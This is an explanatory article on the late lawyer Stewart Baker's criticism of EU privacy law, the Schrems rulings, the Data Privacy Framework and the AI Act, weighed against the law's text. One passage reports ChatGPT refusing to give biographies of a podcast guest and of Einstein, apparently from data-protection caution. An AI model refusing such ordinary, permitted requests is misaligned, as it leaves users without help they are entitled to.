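# Stewart Baker's criticism of the EU AI Act and European tech regulation

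## Who Stewart Baker is, what he commented on, and where his views are recorded

Stewart Baker (1947–2026) was an American lawyer who worked on surveillance, cybersecurity and the flow of personal data between countries, partly in government and partly at the Washington law firm Steptoe & Johnson. For ten years he also hosted the Cyberlaw Podcast, a weekly show on technology and security law. He criticized the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, on the show between 2021 and 2024, while EU lawmakers were still working on it. This criticism survives mostly as single sentences and paragraphs in the written notes to the episodes. He had started criticizing European privacy law earlier, and did so at far greater length.

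### Career

Bracy's *Stewart Baker, outspoken voice on cybersecurity and national security law, dies* gives the fullest account of Baker's working life. Baker clerked for Justice John Paul Stevens at the Supreme Court, spent two years at the Department of Education and returned to Steptoe in 1981. From 1992 to 1994 he was general counsel of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. The agency was then promoting the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with a built-in way for law enforcement to decrypt messages. Baker defended the chip in *Wired* in 1994, arguing that it only preserved wiretapping powers the government already had. The chip was out of use by 1996.

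He returned to government in 2004 as general counsel of the commission that examined US intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, and he headed the team that drafted its report. According to his official Department of Homeland Security biography, the Senate confirmed him on 7 October 2005 as the department's assistant secretary for policy. He was the first person to hold the job, in which he negotiated with European governments over travel data, privacy and visas. Washington wanted passenger records as a counterterrorism tool, and European data protection authorities had privacy concerns about handing them over. Baker had therefore dealt with European privacy law long before anyone proposed a European law on AI. In his 2010 book about those years, *Skating on Stilts*, he blamed privacy advocates and some big businesses for keeping the government from measures that might stop future attacks.

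Baker was back at Steptoe by 2009, stayed a partner until 2024 and then ran his own consultancy. Early in 2026 he was still testifying in the Senate in favor of renewing Section 702, which authorizes US agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies, though he granted that officials could abuse it. He died on 30 April 2026 while jogging. Eugene Volokh, the law professor whose group blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, carried many of Baker's posts, described Baker's outlook as "usually quite conservative" in *Our Coblogger Stewart Baker Has Died* (2026).

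The podcast grew out of an office argument in 2013 between Baker and two Steptoe partners, Michael Vatis and Jason Weinstein, about recent privacy and security cases. Baker decided that other people should hear these discussions every week. Baker (2014) told this story in *The Steptoe Cyberlaw Podcast* when Lawfare, a website on national security law, started hosting the show with its ninth episode, on 6 March 2014. Bracy dates the podcast to 2013, while Baker later dated it to 2014. Counting back nine weekly episodes gives a start date of about the beginning of January, so the idea probably dates from 2013 and the show from 2014. The show soon settled into a format of half an hour on the week's legal news with a panel of regulars, followed by an interview.

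Baker announced a break from the show in the notes to episode 499, published on The Volokh Conspiracy blog as *Taking AI Existential Risk Seriously*. The regular news commentary stopped with episode 500 on 11 April 2024, and one more interview followed that month. The show came back "briefly", as Baker (2025) put it in *The Digital Fourth Amendment with Orin Kerr*, on 30 May 2025 for an episode on American search-and-seizure law.

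### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates uses of AI according to the harm they could do. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk. The Act prohibits uses at the highest level, such as social scoring, which ranks people by their conduct or character. The second level covers high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, which companies may sell only if they meet a list of conditions. The third level requires openness, so that people talking to a chatbot, for example, know that it is a machine. The Act sets no rules for the remaining uses, such as spam filters, which the Commission says make up the vast majority of AI systems now in use in the EU.

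Most of the detail concerns the high-risk group. The company that makes the CV software (the "provider") has to assess and reduce its risks, train it on data good enough to limit discriminatory results, and build it to keep logs. It has to write technical documentation for the authorities and clear information for the employers who will use the software. The software must also be accurate, secure and open to human oversight. An employer who uses it (the "deployer") has to ensure that a person oversees it, and both companies must report serious incidents.

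American readers may find this arrangement odd for a law about rights. Kaminski and Selbst explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that the core of the Act copies the EU's product safety system, which covers toys and medical devices. A provider completes a "conformity assessment", puts the CE mark on the product, and may then sell it in every member state, while national authorities monitor the market for problems. Kaminski and Selbst count three tiers where the Commission counts four, because they group together everything that is neither banned nor high-risk. They also think it is a mistake to read the Act purely as European caution, since its first article lists the uptake of AI among its purposes and a single rulebook stops 27 countries from each restricting AI in its own way. They treat whether the rulebook works as a separate question.

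ChatGPT did not fit this scheme, because a system's purpose decides its tier and a general-purpose AI model, one usable for many tasks, has no single purpose. When the Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, it had narrower systems in mind. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the proposal required makers of pre-trained models to do little more than cooperate with the companies that built products on them. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after ChatGPT's launch, and left the details on general-purpose AI for later. The European Parliament had time to react because it settled its position later, on 14 June 2023. That position put duties directly on the makers of "foundation models", the term then in use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the regulation of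 these models as one of the most heavily lobbied issues in the negotiation. It stayed unresolved until the last round of talks, which ended in a political deal on 8 December 2023.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note prepared for the member states' representatives, sets out the terms of the deal on the AI Act. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The first test for systemic risk is whether training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This figure was a compromise,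 as the Council's mandate had set 10^26 and the Parliament had wanted a threshold below 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model individually. The top fine for prohibited practices is 35 million euros or 7% of annual turnover. The law does not cover national security, which is Baker's field.

The remaining steps were formal. The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, in the chronology kept by European Sources Online, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. (The EU has since amended it and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 at the earliest.)

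Baker's weekly commentary stopped in April 2024, between those two votes, so anything he said about the Act on the regular show concerned a proposal, a negotiating position or an agreed text that was not yet law. Any remark from 2021 or 2022 concerned drafts that placed few firm duties on the makers of models like the one behind ChatGPT. Checking such remarks against the final text without considering their dates would be unfair to him in some cases and too generous in others.

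### The Brussels effect

An American lawyer had a practical reason to follow all this, because EU rules tend to spread beyond the EU. This is usually called the Brussels effect, and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes two forms of it. In the de facto form, companies change what they offer outside the EU even though no local law obliges them to. In the de jure form, other governments adopt rules modelled on the EU's. The standard example of both is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that has applied since 2018.

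Cost drives the de facto form. Most multinationals cannot afford to give up the European market, so they accept its terms. They can then follow one set of practices in Europe and another elsewhere, or a single set worldwide, which is often cheaper. Columbia Business School gives this as the reason so many large non-EU companies follow the GDPR in all their operations.

In 2019 Angela Merkel and Ursula von der Leyen called for a GDPR for artificial intelligence, and the 2022 study concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the coming law. Baker had a low opinion of the GDPR, so he would not have seen the comparison as a point in the law's favor.

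### The show notes and how far to trust them

Baker posted written notes for each podcast episode on Lawfare and the Volokh Conspiracy, and nearly the same text went out in the podcast's own feed. These notes are the record of most of what he said about the AI Act. They are lively and quick to read, but awkward to use as evidence.

One difficulty is that the remarks can be very short. In the notes to episode 499, Baker covers nine stories and then seven "quick hits" of about a line each. The notes mention the EU twice, in a joke about having listeners even there and in a quick hit about an investigation of Apple's app store policies. They leave out any reasoning the panel offered on that story. A remark this short can show which side Baker was on, but not how he would have answered an objection.

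It is also easy to credit Baker with someone else's opinion. When he hosted *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, he usually wrote the episode notes in the first person and often marked the speakers clearly. In the notes for 4 May 2021 (Baker, 2021), for example, Mark MacCarthy thinks the courts will strike down a Florida law on content moderation, and Baker writes "I don't". But in the same notes, two guests lay out the EU's competition case against Apple, and the next sentence, which describes EU competition law as "regulation-friendly" and Apple as likely to have trouble, is unattributed. It sounds like Baker's view, but it could equally be his summary of what the guests said. It is safest to credit him with what he writes in the first person, treat "we" as a shared view, and flag unattributed lines as unattributed. First-person wording is not always available, because the notes to a few episodes, including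 two from March 2024, refer to him as "Stewart".

Baker's podcast material includes jokes and exaggeration, so individual adjectives in it deserve little weight. One episode title in Lawfare's *Latest in Cyberlaw Podcast*, "EUthanizing AI", conveys a mood but no argument. Baker also adjusted his lines for effect. The notes to episode 499 exist in two versions. In the feed, he mocks newspaper editors for thinking face recognition "evil", while the blog has "evil, evil, evil".

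Paul Rosenzweig, a regular on the podcast, recalled in *Remembering Lawfare Contributing Editor Stewart Baker* (Antón, Chesney and colleagues, 2026) that Baker would now and then "say something outrageous just to watch people's heads explode". Rosenzweig added that the provocation almost always had a serious purpose, to expose a hidden assumption or a weak legal footing. Herb Lin, who disagreed with Baker on most policy questions, remembered arguments so carefully built that the flaw was hard to find, and realized only afterwards that Baker had framed the question to suit his answer. These tributes were written within days of a friend's death and lean towards the generous. Still, they are a good reason to look for a serious point behind a wisecrack in the notes, and Lin's is a good reason to check how Baker framed a question before accepting his answer.

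The first episode of *The Cyberlaw Podcast* to cover the Commission's AI Act proposal was posted on 27 April 2021, six days after the proposal came out. Baker was away, and Brian Egan hosted in his place. Paul Hughes explained the proposal, and Egan compared it with principles on AI from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. None of the views in the episode are Baker's, but Lawfare's page carries his byline, so the episode would normally be cited as Baker (2021) and is easily mistaken for his first reaction to the AI Act. He returned as host for the 4 May episode, and his notes for it cover the Apple case and an EU law on removing terrorist content within an hour, but not the AI proposal.

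## His legal case against European privacy law

Baker made his fullest argument against European tech law in July 2020, nine months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It concerns sending personal data to the United States. Under EU law, companies may send such data freely to a foreign country only if the Commission has found that the country protects it well enough (an adequacy decision). The US has no general privacy law, so the two sides agreed on special arrangements for American companies that promised to follow European-style rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, struck down the first arrangement, Safe Harbor, in 2015. In July 2020 it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, because Europeans had no proper way to challenge American surveillance, which was not limited to what was necessary and proportionate. Lawyers call this judgment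 Schrems II, after Max Schrems, the Austrian activist whose complaints about Facebook led to both cases.

Peter Swire, who worked in the White House budget office during the Safe Harbor talks, explained the purpose of export limits on a panel with Baker, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *A Discussion on the US-EU Trans-Atlantic Data Privacy Framework* (2022). He said strict rules inside Europe achieve little if a company can send the data to a country where anyone may post it on the internet. Baker accepted this rationale. In the Federalist Society's *Transatlantic Debate* (2023), where he faced Schrems, he said the limits were originally meant to stop companies from moving data to a haven and spamming everyone whose address they had picked up in Germany. He objected to Europeans later using a rule about companies to discipline American intelligence agencies.

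### The double standard

In *How Can the U.S. Respond to Schrems II?*, Baker (2020) accused the EU's Court of Justice of "judicial imperialism and Eurocentric hypocrisy". The court required American protections to be "essentially equivalent" to those in EU law, while admitting that it could not enforce the same rights against the EU's own member states. Baker argued that the judges had written rules that none of the governments appointing them would have to follow.

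Schrems largely conceded this point in the 2023 debate. "There is hypocrisy in the EU law at that specific point," he said, because the member states kept national security out of EU law when they signed the treaties. British intelligence therefore had this exemption until Brexit made Britain a foreign country. But Schrems also pointed out that the court had ruled against member states that made companies store customers' data for the police, and he said there were ten to twenty similar European cases. Baker answered that courts in France and Germany had refused to go along. That may be so, but it undercuts his claim in the same debate that the rules apply only to the United States. His narrower complaint about intelligence services holds up.

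Theodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble who spoke on the Regulatory Transparency Project panel, conceded that several member states, perhaps all, would fail to meet parts of the standard as European regulators interpret it. French surveillance law, for example, gave foreigners no judicial redress. He said this made no legal difference because American law is compared with the standard, not with what some member states do. I think he is right about the law, but an American official deciding how much to concede could still reasonably ask why France gets away with it.

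### Fines on companies

The CJEU could not give orders to the NSA, so the pressure fell on companies. Baker pointed out that a company sending data to the US without a valid legal basis risked a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide income. He saw this as a way to "kill or cripple" programs such as Section 702. The court had left open whether companies could rely on standard contract clauses, but Baker thought these would fail because a private contract cannot cancel a company's duties under Section 702. By November 2020 he was a little more hopeful, writing in the notes to an episode that a US government white paper had "some pretty good ideas" for saving the clauses. He also used the phrase "hypocritical European imperialism" in that episode.

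On the 2022 panel, Baker described the intelligence program he feared losing. If members of ISIS open Gmail accounts, their messages pass through the United States, where the government can require Google to hand them over. He called this probably the most important intelligence program the US had ever had against modern terrorism, and said much of the intelligence went back to Europe as warnings.

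European regulators turned out to be strict. Christakis told the panel that they had ruled against websites using Google Analytics, which measures web traffic, although Google said no American intelligence agency had ever asked for that data. The Berlin authority had just told a university to stop using the video service Webex. Yet most companies carried on in what Christakis called a "grey zone" and hoped no regulator would act against them. Baker had judged the legal risk about right, but the general cutoff of data did not happen.

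### China and the WTO

In the 2020 article, Baker wrote that European officials had spent 20 years pressing Washington for concessions while leaving China alone, because China had signaled that it would not tolerate interference. But in podcast notes published the same day, he wrote that the judgment put the EU on a "collision course with China". Both statements can be true if the rule covers China on paper but nobody enforces it there, which is roughly the position he defended later. Swire confirmed on the panel that the judges' standard applies to every country outside the EU, including China, and said the judges had heard about China several times during oral argument.

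The angriest exchange in the Federalist Society debate was about enforcement. Schrems said that about 700 of his organization's 800 cases involved transfers to the US and only one involved China. He explained that China had never asked for an adequacy decision, so there was none to challenge, and that with ten lawyers he had to choose his cases. Baker replied that sending data to China must then be even more illegal. Schrems agreed, and Baker told him he should be ashamed of himself.

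Schrems's numbers are weaker evidence than he suggested, because he chose the cases, and complaints about American services will naturally show American transfers. They do offer an explanation other than hostility to America, which is that a small group of litigators went after the services Europeans use most. But regulators did not need to wait for Schrems. On the 2022 panel, Baker said he would call Europe's conduct discriminatory until it took real action against someone else. In May 2023, Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros over transfers to the US. It took the kind of action Baker had asked for, though late, in May 2025, when it fined TikTok 530 million euros, mostly over transfers to China.

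Baker built his trade argument on this unequal treatment. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services lets countries restrict data flows to protect privacy, unless they do so through "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail". Baker thought the EU plainly failed this test because it pursued America for minor privacy violations while ignoring China's serious ones. On paper, though, the EU treats China worse, as China has no adequacy decision. His case therefore depends on the enforcement record. It also requires showing that conditions in the countries compared are alike, which he did not try to do in the article. He wrote as if the law were clear, but in Georgetown Law's *Privacy as a Non Tariff Barrier to Trade* (2026), trade scholars were still debating whether WTO rules can apply to privacy regulation.

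### Who broke the deals

The article also accuses Europe of "signing and breaking half a dozen agreements". Baker repeated the charge on the 2022 panel, saying of the deals Swire had described and others that "every one of them was broken by the European Union".

This treats two institutions that disagreed as one. The Commission negotiated Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield and found American protections adequate, and the court overruled it. Baker himself complained about this in the article. Schrems added in the debate that an adequacy decision is a unilateral act by the EU, even if negotiations precede it, and so is not a treaty with the US. Baker preferred to call Privacy Shield a binding executive agreement, but he also wrote that the American negotiators had failed to get a binding promise in return for theirs, so by his own account the EU had no binding promise to break. He could fairly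 say that the US made concessions to get a deal, lost the deal, and then faced demands for more.

### The five remedies

Baker wanted the US to begin by withdrawing its concessions to Europe. He would have taken away the rights Europeans had under the Judicial Redress Act over their data in American files, and abolished the office of the ombudsperson appointed to hear their complaints about surveillance. He would also have revoked PPD-28, President Obama's directive limiting what intelligence agencies could do.

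Baker next proposed tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president penalize countries for unfair trade practices. He suggested targeting German cars, aircraft parts, Irish whiskey and French wine, so that every member state had something to lose. He hoped the months of preparation would bring Europe to negotiate, so that the tariffs would never take effect. He also proposed an alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and perhaps India, which had their own adequacy troubles, provided they also prepared sanctions.

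The fourth idea was a workaround based on EU law leaving national security to the member states. A single country, such as Poland, could sign a security agreement with Washington that let data flow to the US in exchange for counterterrorism intelligence. Companies would set up subsidiaries in Warsaw, move their European data there and export it. Baker offered this as a way to gain time and admitted he did not know whether it would survive in court.

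Last, Baker wanted a treaty in which the EU would promise never to interrupt data flows over this issue again. He argued that a newer treaty would override both the GDPR, which is a regulation, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which rests on a treaty. Christakis, who disagreed with him on much else, told the Regulatory Transparency Project panel that a treaty might be more solid and could bind both sides. But he expected the EU to first ask the CJEU, the court Baker was trying to get around, whether the text was compatible with the Charter. If the court said no, the EU could not sign.

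Others thought the US should change its own system instead. Swire, Christakis and Kenneth Propp designed an independent body within the executive branch to review Europeans' complaints. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate, also favored reform over retaliation. Swire was cautiously optimistic that the court would accept a serious attempt, partly because the war in Ukraine had reminded judges from eastern Europe of the value of American intelligence. Baker thought the judges could reject the proposal in three sentences, by saying that they had asked for a court and this body was not one.

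President Biden chose reform, issuing an executive order in October 2022 that limited surveillance and set up a two-stage review of complaints, first by a civil liberties officer and then by a new Data Protection Review Court. Baker thought the order was bad for Americans' privacy and for the clarity of intelligence reports, but he called the review system "cleverly designed to discourage litigant grandstanding". A month later, in the notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast, he called the new court the "Euroappeasement court".

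He also still favored retaliation. On the September panel, he suggested extending American electric-vehicle subsidies to European cars for as long as data kept flowing. In the podcast notes later that year, he wrote that the existing subsidies, which excluded German-made cars, were very likely a WTO violation but "easy to defend" as retaliation for the GDPR. This is more a debating point than a legal defense, and he did not claim that Congress had passed the subsidies to retaliate.

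### The debate with Schrems

Baker described his hour-long discussion with Schrems in June 2023 as "civil, pointed, occasionally raucous". Baker opened by saying that there was "a whiff of colonialism" in a European body's ruling on whether another country's law is adequate. After negotiating an adequacy deal for the Department of Homeland Security, he had given his team underwear stamped "European Union Certified Adequate".

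Schrems and Baker mostly discussed redress. Schrems explained that a European who suspects surveillance must complain through a national data protection authority. The executive order fixes the wording of the American officer's reply, which neither confirms nor denies that any surveillance took place. An appeal gets the same answer. Schrems called this a judgment written before anyone had brought the case. Baker said that no intelligence service could do much better, since otherwise Vladimir Putin could write in and ask what the US had on him. He said that Germany, France and Britain give similar answers, and that the American system at least appoints someone to argue the complainant's side.

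Baker and Schrems disagreed less than they seemed to. Schrems thought an executive order could satisfy the CJEU, without an act of Congress, if it gave people rights they could enforce before a judge. Baker said the US Constitution did not allow this for people who could show no concrete harm. He agreed that Section 702 surveillance would violate the Fourth Amendment if its targets were Americans. Schrems argued that the CJEU could hardly accept as adequate for Europeans a level of protection that would be unconstitutional for Americans. Baker replied that the executive order gave Europeans extra protections for that very reason.

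The last question, from the audience, was about large language models. Baker thought that training a model on personal data would be difficult, though not impossible, to defend under the GDPR, and that nobody could remove one person's data afterwards. He said the law therefore "probably raises serious questions about the legitimacy of every large language model". Schrems was less sure, because no court had yet settled when a company's own interests justify such training, but he agreed that illegal training could get a model shut down.

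### The fate of the Data Privacy Framework

On the 2022 panel, Baker predicted that the new arrangement, now called the Data Privacy Framework, "won't last four years". The Commission adopted its adequacy decision for the framework on 10 July 2023. The framework was still in force in October 2026, four years after Biden's order, but four years from the adequacy decision will not have passed until July 2027.

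The courts have so far gone against Baker. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, arguing that the Data Protection Review Court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior approval. The General Court upheld the decision in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). Latombe's appeal is now pending before the higher court, the CJEU, which struck down both earlier arrangements. The framework had more than 3,700 participants that November, according to Duball (2026) in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*.

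A newer threat to the framework came from Washington, where the US Supreme Court upheld the president's removal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The commission enforces the promises companies make under the framework, and the adequacy decision relies on its independence. European data protection authorities asked for a review in July 2026, and Schrems said in August that his team was drafting a new challenge. According to Duball, officials on both sides told a privacy conference in November that the ruling changed nothing in practice. If they are wrong, the ruling could bring the framework down over its commercial rules, which Baker and Schrems had both treated as settled in 2023.

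### Section 301 and European digital rules

The US government has made the threat Baker recommended, though in disputes over competition law rather than privacy. The Washington Times reported in September 2025 that President Trump was threatening a Section 301 investigation over a $3.5 billion EU fine on Google. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including DHL and SAP, that might face fees or restrictions, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

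The EU fined Google again on 23 July 2026, imposing 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest platforms. Trump announced a trade investigation the next day and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The US did impose Section 301 duties on European goods that month, but over forced labor. In November it proposed a further 15% tariff under the same law, over manufacturing practices (Financial News, 2026, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*).

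None of this shows that Baker influenced the policy. Section 301 is an old tool, and others also argued for using it here. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) recommended it if talks on the Digital Markets Act failed. But the episode partly tests his theory that a credible threat would make Europe back down. The EU had heard that threat at least twice by July 2026, and it still fined Google.

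## What he said about the AI Act, and whether the law's text bears it out

Baker's case against the AI Act is scattered across podcast notes, most of them from 2023. He was away when the show first covered the proposal in April 2021, and his known comments on the law itself begin about two years later, after ChatGPT had made AI a prominent topic.

One remark from December 2022 comes close. According to that month's notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast, Baker and his guests tried out the newly released ChatGPT. Richard Stiennon had asked it for his own biography and for Einstein's, and it refused, "almost certainly" on data protection grounds, according to the notes. Baker then suggested that ChatGPT had beaten Google to a public relations triumph because Google had even more lawyers telling its AI what not to say. He acknowledged that this was speculation, and he gave no evidence about either company.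 Data protection does not explain the Einstein refusal well, because the GDPR does not protect the dead. OpenAI may instead have wanted to stop a program that invented facts from writing about people.

By April 2023 governments everywhere were announcing plans for AI. *The international regulatory dogpile on AI*, the notes to episode 453 on The Volokh Conspiracy, says they had "mostly dusted off their old prejudices", with Europe "obsessed with data protection". The notes don't name the speaker, but the remark sounds like Baker's. The criticism fits Italy, whose privacy regulator had just blocked ChatGPT, better than it fits the AI Act, which is based on product safety law. Two weeks earlier, Baker and Dmitri Alperovitch had doubted that the Italian regulator had any clear jurisdiction over a company that sold nothing in Italy.

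### Add-on compliance

Jurisdiction is also central to Baker's main argument about the Act. In the notes to episode 457, which Lawfare published in May 2023, he wrote that he and Maury Shenk, a technology lawyer and regular guest, doubted the Act would match the GDPR's impact outside Europe, partly because the EU lacked the same "jurisdictional hooks" in AI. They argued that the EU was essentially regulating what AI companies could sell there, so companies would build for other markets first and "bolt on European use restrictions as an afterthought".

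The contrast with the GDPR is partly right. The GDPR's export rules still apply to Europeans' data after it is sent to other countries, which is why the Schrems cases concerned American surveillance. The AI Act has no such rule and does not cover a system built in California for Californians.

But the Act covers more than sales. Article 2 also applies it to providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Commission's proposal already contained nearly the same words. MacCarthy and Propp (2021) pointed out in *Machines Learn That Brussels Writes the Rules* that this wording could cover companies with no presence in the European market. So Baker and Shenk's description was too narrow even for the proposal. Whether companies can keep their European compliance separate depends on the product.

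### A hiring tool

Suppose a company in Ohio sells software that ranks job applicants, which the Act classifies as a high-risk use. If its customers are all American employers filling American jobs, the Act does not apply. To sell in Germany, the company can make a European edition with the required logs, documentation and controls for a human reviewer, and keep selling the original in the United States. Article 10 gives it another reason to make separate editions, because the training data must suit the place where customers will use the system, and records of applicants in Ohio may not represent applicants in Munich.

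Baker and Shenk were largely right about products like this, though "afterthought" makes the work sound too easy. The company can write a manual at the end, but it may have to retrain the software to meet the rules on data and accuracy.

Suppose a manufacturer in Munich hires a recruitment agency in Ohio, which runs the software on its own computers and emails back a shortlist. Nobody has sold any AI in the EU, yet the agency and the software company may both fall under the Act because the manufacturer uses the shortlist in Munich. The Act's preamble gives a similar outsourcing example, but it refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, so a software company that never expected European use could argue that the Act doesn't cover it. The agency could still follow the Act only for its European clients. Article 2 therefore contradicts what Baker and Shenk said about sales, but only slightly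 weakens their prediction about separate products.

None of this binds hiring tools yet, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties that were due to take effect in August 2026 (Skadden, 2026).

### A general-purpose model

The argument works less well for the models behind products like ChatGPT. A developer typically trains one large model at great expense and offers it everywhere. Some of its duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025 (Skadden, 2025), are easy to meet after training. The developer can write the technical documentation, publish a summary of the training content and appoint a representative in the EU without changing the model.

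The copyright duty is harder to add after a model is trained. Article 53 requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets owners reserve their work from text and data mining. If a Spanish newspaper reserves its articles, the developer has to respect that choice while collecting data, because it cannot later remove the articles for European users alone. Baker understood the technical problem. A month after episode 457, he told Schrems that nobody could remove one person's data from a trained model.

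In the June 2023 notes to The Cyberlaw Podcast, Baker praised Japan for deciding, as he understood it, that training on copyrighted work would bring no liability there. He expected companies to flock to Japan and enjoy "at least an arguable immunity" around the world. The Act's preamble, however, says the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the training took place. If so, a developer that trained its model in Tokyo would still need a policy to sell it in Europe. But a preamble is not binding by itself, and lawyers disagree about how far EU copyright law can apply to training done abroad.

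The duties for models with systemic risk also concern the model itself. The developer has to test it for dangerous capabilities and protect it from theft, even if it sits on a server in Texas, and filtering the European version of a chatbot would not meet either duty.

In June 2023, Baker cited Stanford research that, he said, suggested all the models released so far were "already in violation" of the Act. The researchers had compared existing models with the Parliament's draft. Duane Morris' *The AI Update* (2023) reports that none complied fully. The open-source model BLOOM scored highest, with 36 points out of 48, while GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 scored in the 20s. The draft was not law, so nobody was violating it, but it would have required more of developers than restrictions on how Europeans used their products.

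A developer can still keep a model out of Europe. The rule about output covers AI systems, while the duties on general-purpose models start only when a company places the model on the EU market. In February 2024, Baker predicted that the Act would not become a "GDPR-style triumph" because Europe's market was "now small enough for AI companies to ignore" if regulators arbitrarily increased the pressure on them. For models, the argument that companies can leave the market is better than the argument that they can adapt to it cheaply, though it depends on how much revenue a company is willing to lose.

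Baker's add-on argument was stronger against the Commission's original proposal, which required little of model developers. Parliamentary committees had voted to put duties on those developers only five days before episode 457. Such additions weaken his argument, and he dismissed them in the same paragraph.

### The risk tiers

He gave his clearest view of the risk tiers in the same paragraph. The Act, he wrote, "started life as a coherent if aggressive policy about high risk models" and then "collapsed into a welter of half-thought-out improvisations" after ChatGPT's unexpected success. ("Models" is imprecise, as the proposal sorted AI by use.) He thought the original went too far, but he called it coherent, and his complaint was about what lawmakers had added. MacCarthy and Propp, who welcomed the proposal, also thought it had a "sound risk-based structure".

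In July 2023 Baker pointed to an open letter from dozens of business executives in Europe who complained, in his summary, that the Act "kludged" generative AI into a framework where it didn't really fit. "And you thought I was the EU-basher," he added. The Act's text partly supports this criticism. It classes a hiring tool as high-risk because of what employers do with it, but it can impose extra duties on a model's developer because of how much computing power was used to train the model. The final Act deals with this mismatch by giving general-purpose models their own chapter, which is tidier than forcing them into its risk tiers but means that the Act no longer follows a single principle.

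Baker was more suspicious of a new version that appeared in October. He noted that it included plans to fund enforcement through fees, and suggested that the drafters were already adjusting its scope to collect money from "popular but not especially risky AI models". Under the text adopted in 2024, model developers pay no supervisory fee. His point about popularity has more support in the text. When the Commission decides whether to designate a model as a systemic risk, it may consider the model's reach, and it presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. But popularity is only one of several criteria, and a widely used model can do more damage, so the rule is not evidence of the motive he alleged.

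### Regulating other people's companies

Baker saw no advantage in regulating first. In May 2023 he mocked Senator Richard Blumenthal for "panicking" that Europe was ahead in what Baker called "industry-killing regulation". That June, in the notes to episode 464, Lawfare's *Sen. Schumer Tackles AI Regulation*, he made the same criticism of Senator Mark Warner, writing that anyone who complained that the EU or China was getting ahead in AI regulation "doesn't quite understand the race we're running". He presumably meant the race to build the technology, since he turned next to the danger of China surprising the United States in AI.

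He also disliked the EU's efforts to persuade other countries to adopt its framework, a "struggling campaign" that he and the law professor Gus Hurwitz discussed in episode 469, The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Leaders Bring Washington a Bag of Promises*. The episode's notes include the joking advice that Europeans who object to being called "regulatory neocolonialists" should not tell former colonies to change their laws to match Europe's. The joke continues his complaint to Schrems about "a whiff of colonialism", but the case for it is weaker here. An adequacy decision has consequences for the country concerned, whereas a government can decline to adopt the AI Act's approach, and the notes mention no threat or penalty for doing so.

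Most of what Baker said about the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online content, also dates from 2023. In May, another guest, Adam Candeub, covered the EU's choice of 19 companies for the strictest rules. The notes list one European company, two Chinese and the rest American, and attribute this mix to an enthusiasm for "regulating other countries' companies". But the DSA applies these rules to services based on their number of European users, so the list mostly reflects which services Europeans use.

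Episode 470 came out in September 2023, just after these rules took effect. *TechnoColonialism* (Baker, 2023) calls the DSA "Exhibit 1" of foreign countries using the success of American technology to impose their priorities on the United States. Michael Ellis, a former government lawyer, explained the law, and the notes describe its changes as "nominally in Europe but as a practical matter in the U.S. as well". They also mention a requirement to promote government content in a declared crisis, which overstates the law. The Commission can require the largest platforms to act in a crisis, and displaying official information prominently is one option, but each platform chooses its own measures.

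Baker found a "silver lining" in the DSA. Texas and Florida had passed laws requiring social media companies to explain their content decisions, and the companies were telling the courts that this was impossible. If they did it for Europe, he argued, that excuse would be less convincing.

The prediction that the DSA would change American services in practice is hard to reconcile with the one in the notes to episode 457, that the AI Act would end up as an add-on. There may be a good reason for the difference, but Baker did not give one. By November he was leaning towards thinking that European social media rules would end up as an add-on too. Facebook had responded to European privacy rulings by offering an ad-free subscription only in Europe, which he said raised doubts about how far the Brussels effect could reach.

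In the same September episode, Baker and Cristin Flynn Goodwin noted that China had watered down its AI rules in August, "moving away from the EU model" towards the ethical and voluntary approach of Britain and America, and added "For now". China's rules on generative AI were softer than the first draft, but they were binding, so "voluntary" was the wrong word.

### The Brussels Defect

In November 2023 the negotiations on the Act nearly broke down, and Baker enjoyed it. In his notes to episode 481, published on The Volokh Conspiracy as *The Brussels Defect*, he compared the Act to a start-up's product launched too early, which Silicon Valley investors consider worse than launching late. He wrote that the EU had released the law too soon in pursuit of the Brussels effect, and that its negotiators now faced "what looks like a third rewrite." Mark MacCarthy, the technology policy scholar who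 wrote the 2021 article with Propp, said on the show that France and Germany had demanded an overhaul and members of the Parliament had walked out.

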